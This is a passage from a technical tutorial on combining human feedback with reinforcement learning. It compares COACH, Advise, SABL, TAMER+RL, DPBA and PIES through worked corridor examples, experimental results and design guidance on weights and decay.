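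The comparison may be unfair to TAMER because it used a simplified version. According to the paper's formula, that version added a fifth of each signal to a running total, whereas the original moves a prediction towards the feedback.

### COACH on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, so each feedback signal had to apply to many actions. COACH handles this with an eligibility trace, a running sum of the ∇π/π terms from recent steps that shrinks by a factor λ at every step. Feedback multiplies the whole trace, so recent actions receive most of the credit.

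The trainer, one of the paper's authors, could give feedback of −1, 1 or 4. For −1 and 1, λ was 0.95, which halves an action's credit every 0.45 seconds. For 4, λ was 0.9999, so the credit takes nearly four minutes to halve and one press could reward a whole sequence of actions.

The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away from it, then to do the same with a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then gave the robot a 4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

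With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simple behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons. To demonstrate one cause, MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were present, it correctly stayed still, but it moved forward after they gave it a single reward.

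Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 4 for staying, which is the right action, and 3 for moving forward. If the trainer gives staying a reward of 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the prediction for staying falls to 2.5, below the prediction for moving forward. Staying now looks worse because the approval was weaker than usual, as approval from a satisfied trainer often is. Under COACH, any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely.

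### Deep COACH

The robot relied on image features that the researchers had designed for the ball and the cylinder. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaced them with a neural network that learned from raw images in the video game Minecraft. They made three main changes to COACH:

- **Pretraining:** as in Deep TAMER, part of the network learned from game images before the trainer gave any feedback.
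- **Replay:** the program stored stretches of up to ten steps, each ending with a signal from the trainer, and reused them for many updates. It weighted each stored action by its current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it.
- **Entropy regularisation:** an extra term kept the action probabilities close together, so that a few signals could visibly change what the agent did.

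In Deep COACH, Arumugam and colleagues kept what they describe as COACH's practice of always taking the most probable action, because random moves would have confused the trainer. This departs from the policy-gradient theory, in which the agent draws actions at random from its policy, so MacGlashan and colleagues' convergence argument does not cover Deep COACH.

Two of the paper's authors trained agents on two tasks, giving fewer than a hundred feedback signals over 10 to 15 minutes each time. One task was to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER agents both did this consistently after a few episodes. Agents using the original COACH, which had the same pretrained features but a simpler policy, often failed, and some got stuck repeating one action whatever the trainer did.

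The other task was to keep walking clockwise around the room. A designer who rewarded the agent for being in a corner would teach it to wait there, but a trainer can disapprove of waiting. Deep COACH agents learned to patrol, while Deep TAMER agents made frequent stops. Both kinds of agent sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH agents nearly always recovered after a few more updates, but some Deep TAMER agents never did.

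Most of the early feedback for Deep COACH was negative, and the trainers gave less as the agent improved. This agrees with the idea that feedback depends on the policy. But these trainers had designed the algorithm around that idea, so their behaviour is not independent evidence for it.

### Counting votes with Advise

A designer can instead treat approval as a claim that an action is right, regardless of how often the agent already takes it. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced Advise, a method that counts each feedback signal as a vote. The trainer's reliability, C, is the probability that a vote is correct.

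Suppose an action has n votes for it and m against. The probability of these votes is proportional to Cⁿ(1 − C)ᵐ if the action is right and to (1 − C)ⁿCᵐ if it is wrong. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule depends only on the difference, Δ = n − m:

probability that the action is right = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. A single favourable vote gives 0.8, and one vote each way gives 0.5, the same as no votes. If C is 0.5, the trainer is guessing, and the result is always 0.5.

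Advise multiplies this probability by the agent's own probability of taking the action, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the agent has learned from the task reward to move right from C with probability 0.4 and left with probability 0.6. The trainer has approved of moving right twice and has never judged moving left. The products are 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.376 for right and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for left, so the agent moves right with probability 0.56.

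Griffith and colleagues go further and assume that only one action in each state is right. A vote for one action then counts against all the others, and the feedback probability for an action a is proportional to:

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

In the example, this gives 0.94 for right and 0.06 for left. The agent multiplies these by its own probabilities and then moves right with probability 0.91.

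A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels turns them into values, which Griffith and colleagues had said they avoided. The algebra supports this objection. When only one action is right, each vote multiplies an action's odds by C/(1 − C), or 4 if C is 0.8, which is equivalent to adding a fixed bonus to the action's score before softmax. But the bonus never enters the agent's return, so votes cannot make avoiding the goal yield a higher return than reaching it.

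### Testing Advise

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the trainer. They compared it with three methods that first convert feedback into a number. One added the number to the reward, and the other two used it to influence the agent's choices. The table shows total reward over 300 episodes, scaled so that 0 is the total for an agent without feedback and 1 is the highest possible total.

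| Feedback | Pac-Man: Advise | Pac-Man: best alternative | Frogger: Advise | Frogger: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always correct | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| One action in ten, always correct | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Half of all actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Every action, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The comparison favored Advise, which was given the trainer's true reliability, while the alternatives kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. When the votes were nearly random, Advise gave them little weight and did about as well as an agent without feedback, while one of the alternatives scored −2.87 in Pac-Man.

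In another test, the trainer was right 80% of the time, but Advise used a different value of C. It mostly ignored the feedback when C was set to 0.55, and learned faster in these games with C set to 1 than with the correct value. However, when C is 1, a single mistaken vote rules out a good action until another vote cancels it. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

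In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried Advise with 26 volunteers, who judged the moves in recorded games of Pac-Man. The researchers set C to 0.7 and gave the judgements to new agents, which then learned from 1,000 games. On the harder of two boards, agents averaged 354 points without feedback, 372 with a program's feedback and 413 with human feedback.

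The people did better than the program because they recognised several ways to win. The program had one winning policy and marked any move outside it as wrong, even if that move also led to a win. The assumption that each state has only one right action can therefore make correct advice less useful.

### What silence means

Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of the moves. COACH and Advise learn nothing when a trainer gives no feedback, although silence can be informative. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) classified trainers by whether they responded to correct actions more than half the time, and whether they did so for incorrect ones.

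| Strategy | Response to correct actions | Response to incorrect actions | Number of trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Usually a reward | Usually silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Usually a reward | Usually a punishment | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually a punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 |

More than half the trainers were reward-focused, so their silence usually meant that the agent had made a mistake. Suppose such a trainer stays silent after 10% of the actions they think are right and 90% of those they think are wrong, and misjudges one action in ten. The trainer then stays silent after a correct action with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and after an incorrect one with probability 0.82. If the action had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, silence lowers that chance to 18%. With a punishment-focused trainer,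 for whom the 10% and 90% are swapped, silence raises it to 82%.

Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this calculation. SABL starts with an assumption about how often the trainer stays silent and looks for the policy that best explains all the feedback, including the silences. I-SABL also infers the trainer's strategy. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in one situation, the algorithm can check whether the trainer tends to be silent after right or wrong actions there.

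In tests of SABL and I-SABL, people trained a cartoon dog to chase rats that came from twelve directions. In the first study, the dog learned every correct response in 53% of sessions with SABL. Two learners that treated feedback as a number did so in 17% and 19% of sessions. In the second study, which recruited only from dog-training forums, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Each rat was a separate problem, so the dog never had to plan ahead.

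Cederborg and colleagues found that agents learned Pac-Man better when the program took silence as approval, even when the volunteers had been told that silence would count as a sign that Pac-Man could have done better. The result may be weak evidence of what the volunteers meant by silence, because the recorded moves were better than random and treating them all as good would have helped anyway.

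Instructions also changed the quality of the feedback. When Cederborg and colleagues told volunteers that silence would count as approval, the average score on the harder board fell from 413 to 371, about the same as the score with the program's feedback. When they told volunteers that silence would count as criticism, the average barely changed, at 410.

### Rewarding or communicating

Psychologists have also studied how people expect a learner to respond to rewards and punishments. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) sets out two models of this expectation. In one, the learner tries to maximise its total reward. In the other, it treats each reward or punishment as a comment on its action.

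The two models predict different feedback. A teacher who expected the agent in the corridor to maximise approval would avoid giving 1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left, because stepping back and forth would bring more approval than reaching G. A teacher who expected the agent to understand comments could give that feedback. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports two experiments, one with isolated actions and one in which the learner changed over time. In both, people's feedback fitted the model of comments on actions better. The title of a later paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, states the same conclusion.

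People seem to view punishment between humans similarly. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* found in experiments that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

These findings are evidence against adding up approval as reward. They do not show whether a designer should use COACH or Advise, because both methods treat feedback as a message about an action: "better than before" in COACH and "the right action" in Advise.

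### When the trainer means something else

| Method | What approval means | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on feedback | An amount to collect over time | Approval for every good move can make the agent avoid the goal |
| TAMER | A fixed rating of the action | Weaker approval for a familiar action can lower its rating |
| COACH | The action beats the agent's usual behaviour | If approval comes only at the goal, earlier actions get no credit without a trace |
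| Advise | The action is right, with probability C | Praise for a mere improvement counts as votes for a poor action |
| SABL | The action is right, and silence is also evidence | A wrong assumption about the trainer's strategy reverses the meaning of silence |

Suppose a trainer compares actions with the agent's past behaviour, but the designer has chosen Advise with the consistency parameter C = 0.8. Early on, the agent keeps moving left from state C, so the trainer approves the first three times it stays put instead. Advise now gives staying a 98% chance of being right. Once the agent has learned to move right, the trainer disapproves of staying, but Advise needs three disapprovals to bring the probability back to 50%. COACH would start making staying less likely after the first.

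Advise is less affected when a trainer stops responding, because it keeps the votes already given. COACH also keeps its policy during this silence. If the trainer instead keeps approving every correct action, COACH can still learn, as it did with the action ratings on the grid.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should control how trainers give feedback, or else develop methods that either work with every kind or infer which kind a trainer is using. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can end up with a suboptimal policy under reward feedback, feedback about the correct policy, and even advantage feedback. They proved that their episodic version, E-COACH, converges with all three kinds of feedback.

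## Combining human feedback with the task reward

TAMER, COACH and Advise can all train an agent on feedback alone. A designer who also has a task reward, R, must decide where the trainer's feedback should enter the learning algorithm. In 2010, Knox and Stone compared eight ways to combine the two under the name TAMER+RL. In each, a person first trains a TAMER agent, and the designer then gives its feedback model, Ĥ, to a new agent that learns from R. Only R defines success, so Ĥ should guide the new agent early on and then lose influence.

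### Eight ways to use a feedback model

In the table, β is a weight that shrinks during training and c is a constant.

| Where Ĥ enters | Method | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Adding to the reward | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| Reward | Potential from Ĥ | R′(sₜ, a) = R(sₜ, a) + c(φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₋₁)), where φ(s) is the highest Ĥ(s, a) in s |
| Features | Extra feature | f′ = f with Ĥ(s, a) appended |
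| Q-values | Initial values | Q(s, a) starts at cĤ(s, a) |
| Q-values | Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + cĤ(s, a), for both choosing actions and updating Q |
| Choice of action | Extra action | The agent gets one more option, "do what Ĥ rates highest", with its own starting value |
| Choice of action | Action biasing | Take the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| Choice of action | Control sharing | With probability β, take the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a); otherwise let the agent choose |

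Knox and Stone multiplied β by 0.98 after each episode. At this rate, a weight that starts at 1 halves every 34 episodes, falls to a tenth after 114, and is below 0.0001 after 500.

The constant c in Q augmentation does not need to decay. The agent adjusts Q until Q + cĤ matches the rewards it receives, so Q gradually corrects for any error in Ĥ. When the values are stored in a table, the method is equivalent to a form of potential-based shaping in which the potential depends on the action as well as the state.

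### Results in Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested the eight methods in Mountain Car, where the agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches the top of the hill. They used feedback models from two of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on this task, the best trainer and a roughly average one. The new agents used Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that passes some credit back to earlier steps.

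Knox and Stone tested each method with optimistic initial Q-values of 0, which is better than any policy can achieve, and with pessimistic ones of about −120, slightly worse than a good policy achieves. They tuned the other settings for Sarsa(λ) alone and kept them fixed. For each method they tried four to six weights, all powers of ten, and reported the best. Every result averages at least 30 runs of 500 episodes.

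A combined method should outperform both of its component agents, the Sarsa(λ) agent and the TAMER agent that simply follows Ĥ. Four methods beat Sarsa(λ) in both total reward and reward over the last 100 episodes: adding to the reward, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing. With the average trainer's model, they also beat TAMER on both measures. With the best trainer's model, all four beat TAMER over the last 100 episodes, but only action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward. Action biasing had the highest total with both models.

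Even after 1,000 episodes of training, Sarsa(λ) agents mostly performed worse than the successful combinations did after 500.

These results come from the pessimistic start, which suited almost every method better. The exception was Sarsa(λ) on its own, which did best with the optimistic start. An optimistic start sets the estimates too high, so they can only fall. If Ĥ steers the agent towards good actions, the estimates for those actions fall first, and the actions the trainer disliked begin to look better. The agent then has to try them to learn that they are worse. With a pessimistic start, a good action's estimate rises when the agent takes it.

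The other four methods had different problems. The extra feature did consistently worse than Sarsa(λ) alone, possibly because changing its weight after one step changes the estimates for every state and action. The extra action helped with the best trainer's model but did much worse than Sarsa(λ) with the average trainer's. Setting the initial values helped only slightly. Knox and Stone suspect that methods that alter the Q-function at the start perform poorly because the tuned settings no longer fit it.

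The potential from Ĥ had the least effect. In the corridor, a trainer who approves of every step right gives all four cells the same φ, so moving between them earns no shaping reward. Knox and Stone conclude that feedback mostly indicates which action is better in a state and carries little information about which state is better. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which would not have used information about states. Their formula also leaves out the discount factor that the invariance theorem requires.

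### Why biasing the choice works better

The earlier experiments used only Mountain Car, and Knox and Stone had chosen the best weight for each method after seeing the results. In *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2011), they retested the four successful methods over a range of weights and added a second task, cart pole. In cart pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up. One of the two researchers trained the feedback model for this task. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) gives a fuller account of the same experiments.

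| Method | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Beat both parents on both measures | Beat both parents on both measures |
| Control sharing | Beat both parents on both measures | Beat both parents on both measures |
| Q augmentation | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures, and TAMER only at the end | Beat both parents, but by less |
| Adding to the reward | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures, and TAMER only at the end | About the same as Sarsa(λ) |

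Action biasing and control sharing were also the least sensitive to the weight. Their performance dropped less when it was badly set, and similar weights worked on both tasks.

The corridor example shows why. Suppose Ĥ predicts 1 for each step right and 0 for each step left, β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the agent is at D, next to the goal. Adding βĤ to the reward gives a bonus of 0.5 per step right, as in the section on shaping rewards. Entering G is then worth 1.5 and looping between D and C is worth 2.37, so the agent avoids the goal. With action biasing, the agent learns Q from the task reward alone, so the best values at D are 1 for right and 0.81 for left. The bias raises the value for right to 1.5, and the agent enters G.

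In this example, adding the feedback to the reward becomes safe once β falls below 0.27, which takes 31 episodes if β is multiplied by 0.98 after each one. But the agent must then unlearn the values it learned from earlier approval. If the designer lowers β only when an episode ends, β never falls for an agent that never reaches G, unless a time limit ends the episode.

Knox and Stone explain the pattern similarly. Designers usually add feedback to the reward to guide exploration, but this affects exploration only indirectly, by distorting the values the agent learns. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly and let the agent learn accurate values from experience. Q augmentation does both to some extent, and its results fell in between.

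Advise also acts on the choice of action. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a related reason for acting on the choice of action, which is that feedback changes the agent's behaviour immediately. Adding human feedback to the reward is still common. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on the task reward plus a weighted prediction of human reward. GUIDE does the same without the weight.

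### Feedback that arrives during learning

In the experiments so far, the trainer had finished giving feedback before the agent began learning from the task reward. A trainer may instead want to step in when they see the agent struggling. A weight that shrinks on a fixed schedule does not suit this kind of training, because feedback given in episode 300 would have almost no effect. The model of the trainer's feedback would also influence the agent in states where the trainer had never given any.

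Knox and Stone therefore let the weight depend on how recently the trainer had trained the agent in similar situations. The agent keeps a trace, e, between 0 and 1 for each feature, f. The features are also scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight is:

β = k × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here k sets the largest possible weight. At each step when the trainer is training the agent, each trace rises by 0.2 times its feature, up to a limit of 1. At all other steps, the traces shrink by a constant factor.

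Suppose the corridor has one feature for each move in each cell, and k is 2. The trainer turns training on, and the agent steps right from C three times. The trace for that move rises to 0.6, so β is 1.2 there. β is still 0 at A, where the agent hasn't been trained. After the trainer leaves, β fades everywhere, and the agent's choices come to depend on the task reward.

The gradual rise also lets the trainer see what the agent has already learned before Ĥ takes control. Control sharing can make training harder because the agent switches abruptly between two policies, and the trainer has trouble judging either.

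One author trained the agents, starting either in the first episode or after they had learned from the task reward alone for 20 episodes in Mountain Car or 25 in cart pole. Because sessions took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in cart pole, each condition had only three runs. Action biasing and control sharing both beat Sarsa(λ) in every condition, but the samples were too small for statistical significance. Control sharing with late training in cart pole came closest to Sarsa(λ), and it still earned almost twice as much reward.

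Agents earned more over a whole run when human training began at the start. To test whether earlier practice still helped, Knox and Stone compared the groups over the same number of episodes after training began. Agents that had practised first did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the other. A trainer who arrives late should therefore build on what the agent has learned instead of starting again.

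### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Fading the feedback protects the goal but also discards good advice. A potential function could keep the advice without changing the best policy, but people rarely think in potentials. An advice function such as "1 for moving right or down, 0 otherwise" is much easier to write. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method, which became known as dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), for automatically converting any such function into a potential.

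DPBA uses a potential Φ(s, a) that depends on the action as well as the state. Let E(s, a) be the advice. The agent learns Φ as a second value function, with −E as its reward, while it learns Q from the shaped task reward. When it takes action a in s, moves to s′ and chooses a′ there, the program makes three calculations:

1. Update the potential, with its own learning rate κ: Φₜ₊₁(s, a) = Φₜ(s, a) + κ(−E(s, a) + γΦₜ(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)).
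2. Calculate the shaping reward: F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a).
3. Update Q with R + F.

The minus sign makes F match the advice. Once Φ has settled, its average value satisfies Φ(s, a) = −E(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′). Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = E(s, a), so on average the agent receives exactly the advice the person wrote. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the method would also keep the best policies of the original task, provided that Φ started at 0.

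They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. The task reward was 1 at the goal, and the advice was 1 for every move right or down. When they added this advice directly to the reward, agents got worse over time because they found loops that earned advice without reaching the goal. With DPBA, agents learned much faster than without advice.

In cart pole, the advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. An episode ended when the pole fell or after 10,000 steps. The table shows averages over 50 runs of 100 episodes, with the best discount factor for each method.

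| Method | Steps per episode, whole run | Steps per episode, last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3,122 | 5,115 |
| Advice added to the reward | 6,821 | 9,511 |
| Advice used directly as a potential | 3,963 | 8,618 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 8,292 | 9,860 |
| DPBA | 9,181 | 9,982 |

DPBA also ranked first when every method used γ = 0.8. But cart pole cannot be used to test whether an agent follows advice at the expense of the goal, because the goal is to keep the episode going. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that a loop that keeps earning advice can help in this task.

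### Where the proof fails

If the shaping reward F equals the advice E on average, the agent receives R + E on average and has the same incentives as if its designer had simply added the advice to the task reward R. Adding arbitrary advice can change which policy is best, so the shaping reward cannot both reproduce such advice and guarantee that the agent's ordinary choices preserve the best policy.

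Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. Harutyunyan and colleagues had added up the shaping rewards from the start of learning, time 0. All the terms cancel except the first, which leaves:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ₀(s, a)

Here Q′ is the value with shaping. If Φ₀ is 0 everywhere, Q′ equals Q, and the agent can choose the action with the highest Q′. But this holds only for the first state and action that the agent encounters. When it reaches a state at a later time t, the sum of its future shaping rewards starts at t, so the remaining term is the potential at that time:

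Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

By then Φ is no longer 0, so to recover the best policy, the agent has to choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a).

Subtracting a potential that depends on the action, Φₜ(s, a), can change the order of the actions. Devlin and Kudenko's proof for changing potentials avoids this problem because their potentials depend only on the state, so subtracting them leaves the order unchanged.

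In the corridor, suppose the advice is 0.5 for each step right and 0 for each step left. The agent has fallen into the loop between C and D, and both value functions have settled. The values at D are:

| Move from D | Shaped value Q′ | Potential Φ | Q′ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, back into the loop | 2.37 | −2.37 | 0 |
| Right, into G | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The agent stays in the loop if it chooses actions by Q′, as it did when the designer added the same bonus to the reward, but it enters G if it chooses by Q′ + Φ.

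### Testing good and bad advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues first reproduced the improvement on the large grid and in a version of cart pole. They then built a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.3. A good adviser gave the agent 1 for each move towards the goal, and a bad adviser gave it 1 for each move away. They ran each test 50 times.

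With bad advice, DPBA agents never settled on the shortest route. They failed because an agent next to the goal gains slightly more by stepping away and returning forever than by entering it. Stepping away and returning earns 1 on every second move, which at γ = 0.3 is worth 1 / (1 − 0.09) = 1.10, while entering the goal earns 1. Too little exploration was not the cause, since the agents still failed when Behboudian and colleagues raised the initial rate of random moves from 10% to 30% and 50%. Agents that used the corrected rule, Q′ + Φₜ, did learn the shortest route.

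With good advice, however, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. The correction uses the latest potential, while the agent received its shaping rewards under earlier potentials. Positive advice makes Φ more and more negative, so the correction subtracts more than the shaping rewards have so far added.

In the corridor, the agent can come to prefer the wrong move after following good advice just once. Suppose Q′ and Φ both start at 0, κ is 0.5, and the adviser gives 1 for moving right from C. When the agent makes this move, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so Q′ does not change, but Φ for the move falls to −0.5. The corrected score for moving right is now −0.5, while the score for moving left is still 0, so the agent prefers to go left.

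In general, each update changes the corrected score by the ordinary task-reward update plus the change in Φ. Good advice makes the change in Φ negative while Φ is settling, and the change averages 0 once Φ has settled. The advice therefore never gives the encouraged action an early advantage. Bahrpeyma notes more generally that the theorem on changing potentials limits which policies can be best but does not determine how an agent learns in finite time.

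### PIES

Behboudian and colleagues replaced DPBA with a simpler method called policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and learns Φ from the negated advice, as before. It combines them only when it chooses an action:

take the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Φ adds up −E, so subtracting it favours actions that lead to more advice reward. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/N after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent runs ordinary Sarsa and can learn the best policy under the usual conditions, regardless of the advice.

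On the two-by-two grid, PIES agents found the shortest route even when the advice was bad. Good advice helped them learn slightly faster than unaided agents, but the grid was so easy that there was little time to save. PIES produced clearer improvements on the 20-by-20 grid and in cart pole, where it also beat corrected DPBA.

Behboudian and colleagues chose N after trying several values. On the small grid, they used 50 for good advice and 5 for bad advice, so the bad advice stopped influencing the agent ten times sooner. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make this choice in advance. The experiments therefore show that PIES can work with either good or bad advice, but they don't show that the same schedule works for both.

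### PIES and action biasing

PIES and action biasing differ mainly in what they add to Q. Action biasing adds Ĥ, a prediction of the trainer's immediate feedback, while PIES adds a long-run value, which can guide the agent towards advice rewards several steps away. Behboudian and colleagues argue that PIES's approach is more general, but they did not test the two methods against each other. They also emphasise that PIES fades the weight on the added term, though Knox and Stone had already done this with action biasing.

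Whether action biasing or PIES is better depends on what the adviser means by the advice. Suppose an adviser in the corridor gives 1 for entering D from C and nothing elsewhere. Action biasing would influence the agent only at C, while PIES could also lead it from A to B and from B to C.

A trainer's approval is different because it already takes the future into account. If the trainer gives 1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left, action biasing favours right in every cell. But as the section on discounting approval showed, the agent can collect more of this approval by looping than by reaching the goal. At D, the loop is worth 2.11 and entering G is worth 1. Once Φ reflects these values, PIES pushes the agent away from the goal until ξ is small enough for the task values to outweigh Φ's influence.

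The advice on the 20-by-20 grid also rewarded loops, but PIES still sped up learning there. The harm from such loops probably depends on how much Φ has learned before ξ fades. Still, most trainers in the earlier sections gave approval of individual actions, which fits action biasing better.

### Dropping advice when it stops helping

A designer can measure whether the advice is working instead of fixing a schedule. In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023), the agent chose at the start of each episode whether to follow Q or the learned advice values, and it learned from both kinds of episode.

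In the simplest version, Lazy PIES, the agent chooses with equal probability whether to use the advice in each episode. Once the average return is lower in episodes with advice than in those without, the agent permanently stops using the advice. An unlucky run of episodes can make it drop good advice, but it never stops pursuing the task reward.

Favouring either the advice or the agent's own policy based on which has earned more reward so far can fail, because advice often earns high reward immediately while the policy needs time to improve. Satsangi and Behboudian showed this on a 20-by-20 grid with a reward of 100 in the far corner. "Friendly" advice led the agent to an easier corner with a reward of only 5. An agent that usually picked the option with the higher average past reward kept following the advice.

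A second version, UPIES, predicts future returns by fitting a curve that can only rise, and adds a bonus for options the agent has tried less often. Despite the friendly advice, it found the best policy almost as quickly as an agent with no advice, and when the advice was good, it learned faster than an unaided agent. The curve assumes that returns never get worse with practice, which is not always true. In all these tests, the advice came from rules or trained agents, so the tests did not measure how well the methods work with people who tire or change their standards.

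### Choosing a method, a weight and a decay rate

All of this assumes that the task reward is right. If it is wrong, the feedback has to change the goal and must not fade, as in ITERS. Otherwise, a designer can proceed as follows:

1. **Decide what the feedback describes.** For approval of individual actions, start with action biasing. If the sizes of the Q-values are unknown, control sharing is easier to set because its weight is a probability. For a judgement of how promising a state is, use a state potential. For advice that rewards later events, try PIES. If the learner has no Q-values, adding to the reward may be the simplest option, but the designer then has to check for loops.
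2. **Choose starting Q-values slightly below what a good policy would earn.** In Knox and Stone's experiments, nearly every combination did better with such a start than with an optimistic one.
3. **Set the starting weight by comparing gaps.** In action biasing, the trainer overrules the agent when β times the gap between two actions in Ĥ exceeds the gap in Q. When all Q-values are equal, even a tiny β decides the move. As the estimates spread apart, the weight has to be larger to have an effect. In their live-training experiments, Knox and Stone used maximum weights of 100 and 200 for action biasing, but only 2 and 1 for control sharing. It is sensible to try powers of ten, as they did.
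4. **Set the decay by deciding how long a mistake may last.** Suppose the trainer wrongly prefers left at C, with feedback of 1 for left and −0.5 for right. The agent has learned the correct values, which differ by 0.171. It will overrule the trainer once β is below 0.171 / 1.5 = 0.114. From a starting weight of 1, this takes 108 episodes at 0.98 per episode and 21 at 0.9.
5. **Let the weight depend on recent training if the trainer will return.** If the quality of the advice is unknown, include some episodes without it and compare the returns.

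Some evidence favours raising the weight on human feedback during training instead of fading it out. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) trained agents on feedback decoded from people's brain activity. Of the three weights tested, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the highest gave the fastest learning and the best final returns. The paper suggests starting with a low weight to encourage exploration and raising it later. This could suit reliable feedback that the designer wants to keep as part of the goal. But the feedback then has the most influence at the end of training, so the best policy is no longer protected from the trainer's errors, as it is when the feedback fades.

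A few patterns during training suggest that one of these choices was wrong:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval rises while the task return falls | The agent is collecting approval in a loop | Stop adding feedback to the reward; bias the choice of action |
| The agent learns no faster than one without feedback | The weight is too small or fades too soon | Raise the weight, then slow the decay |
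| Returns improve sharply as the weight falls | The feedback is holding the agent back | Fade it faster or drop it |
| Returns collapse as the weight falls | The agent has relied on Ĥ without learning good Q-values | Slow the decay and include more episodes without feedback |
| The agent abandons approved actions soon after trying them | The initial Q-values are too high | Lower them |
| Behaviour switches abruptly while the trainer is watching | Control sharing is alternating between two policies | Use action biasing |

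## Collecting feedback in real time and training on without the person

Any method that learns from a trainer's signals has to match each signal to the action it refers to. Someone watching a moving agent needs time to notice a mistake and press a button, and the agent may have taken several more steps by then. If the program credits the signal to the latest step, it may punish a good move.

*DQN-TAMER* (2018) describes maze experiments that show the effect of ignoring this delay. An agent that added feedback to its reward did better than one without feedback when the feedback arrived immediately, but only about as well when it arrived late. The most robust agent kept its feedback model separate from its Q-values and multiplied the model's weight by 0.9999 at every step.

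### Spreading a signal over several actions

TAMER and Deep TAMER don't try to pick out a single action. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the trainer's delay, and the program divides the credit accordingly. If a step lasted from time tˢ to time tᵉ and the signal came at time tᶠ, the step's weight is:

w = probability that the delay is between tᶠ − tᵉ and tᶠ − tˢ

For Deep TAMER, Warnell and colleagues assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds were equally likely. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which studies spoken feedback, follows Knox and Stone in using a gamma distribution, a curve that rises quickly to a peak and then tails off.

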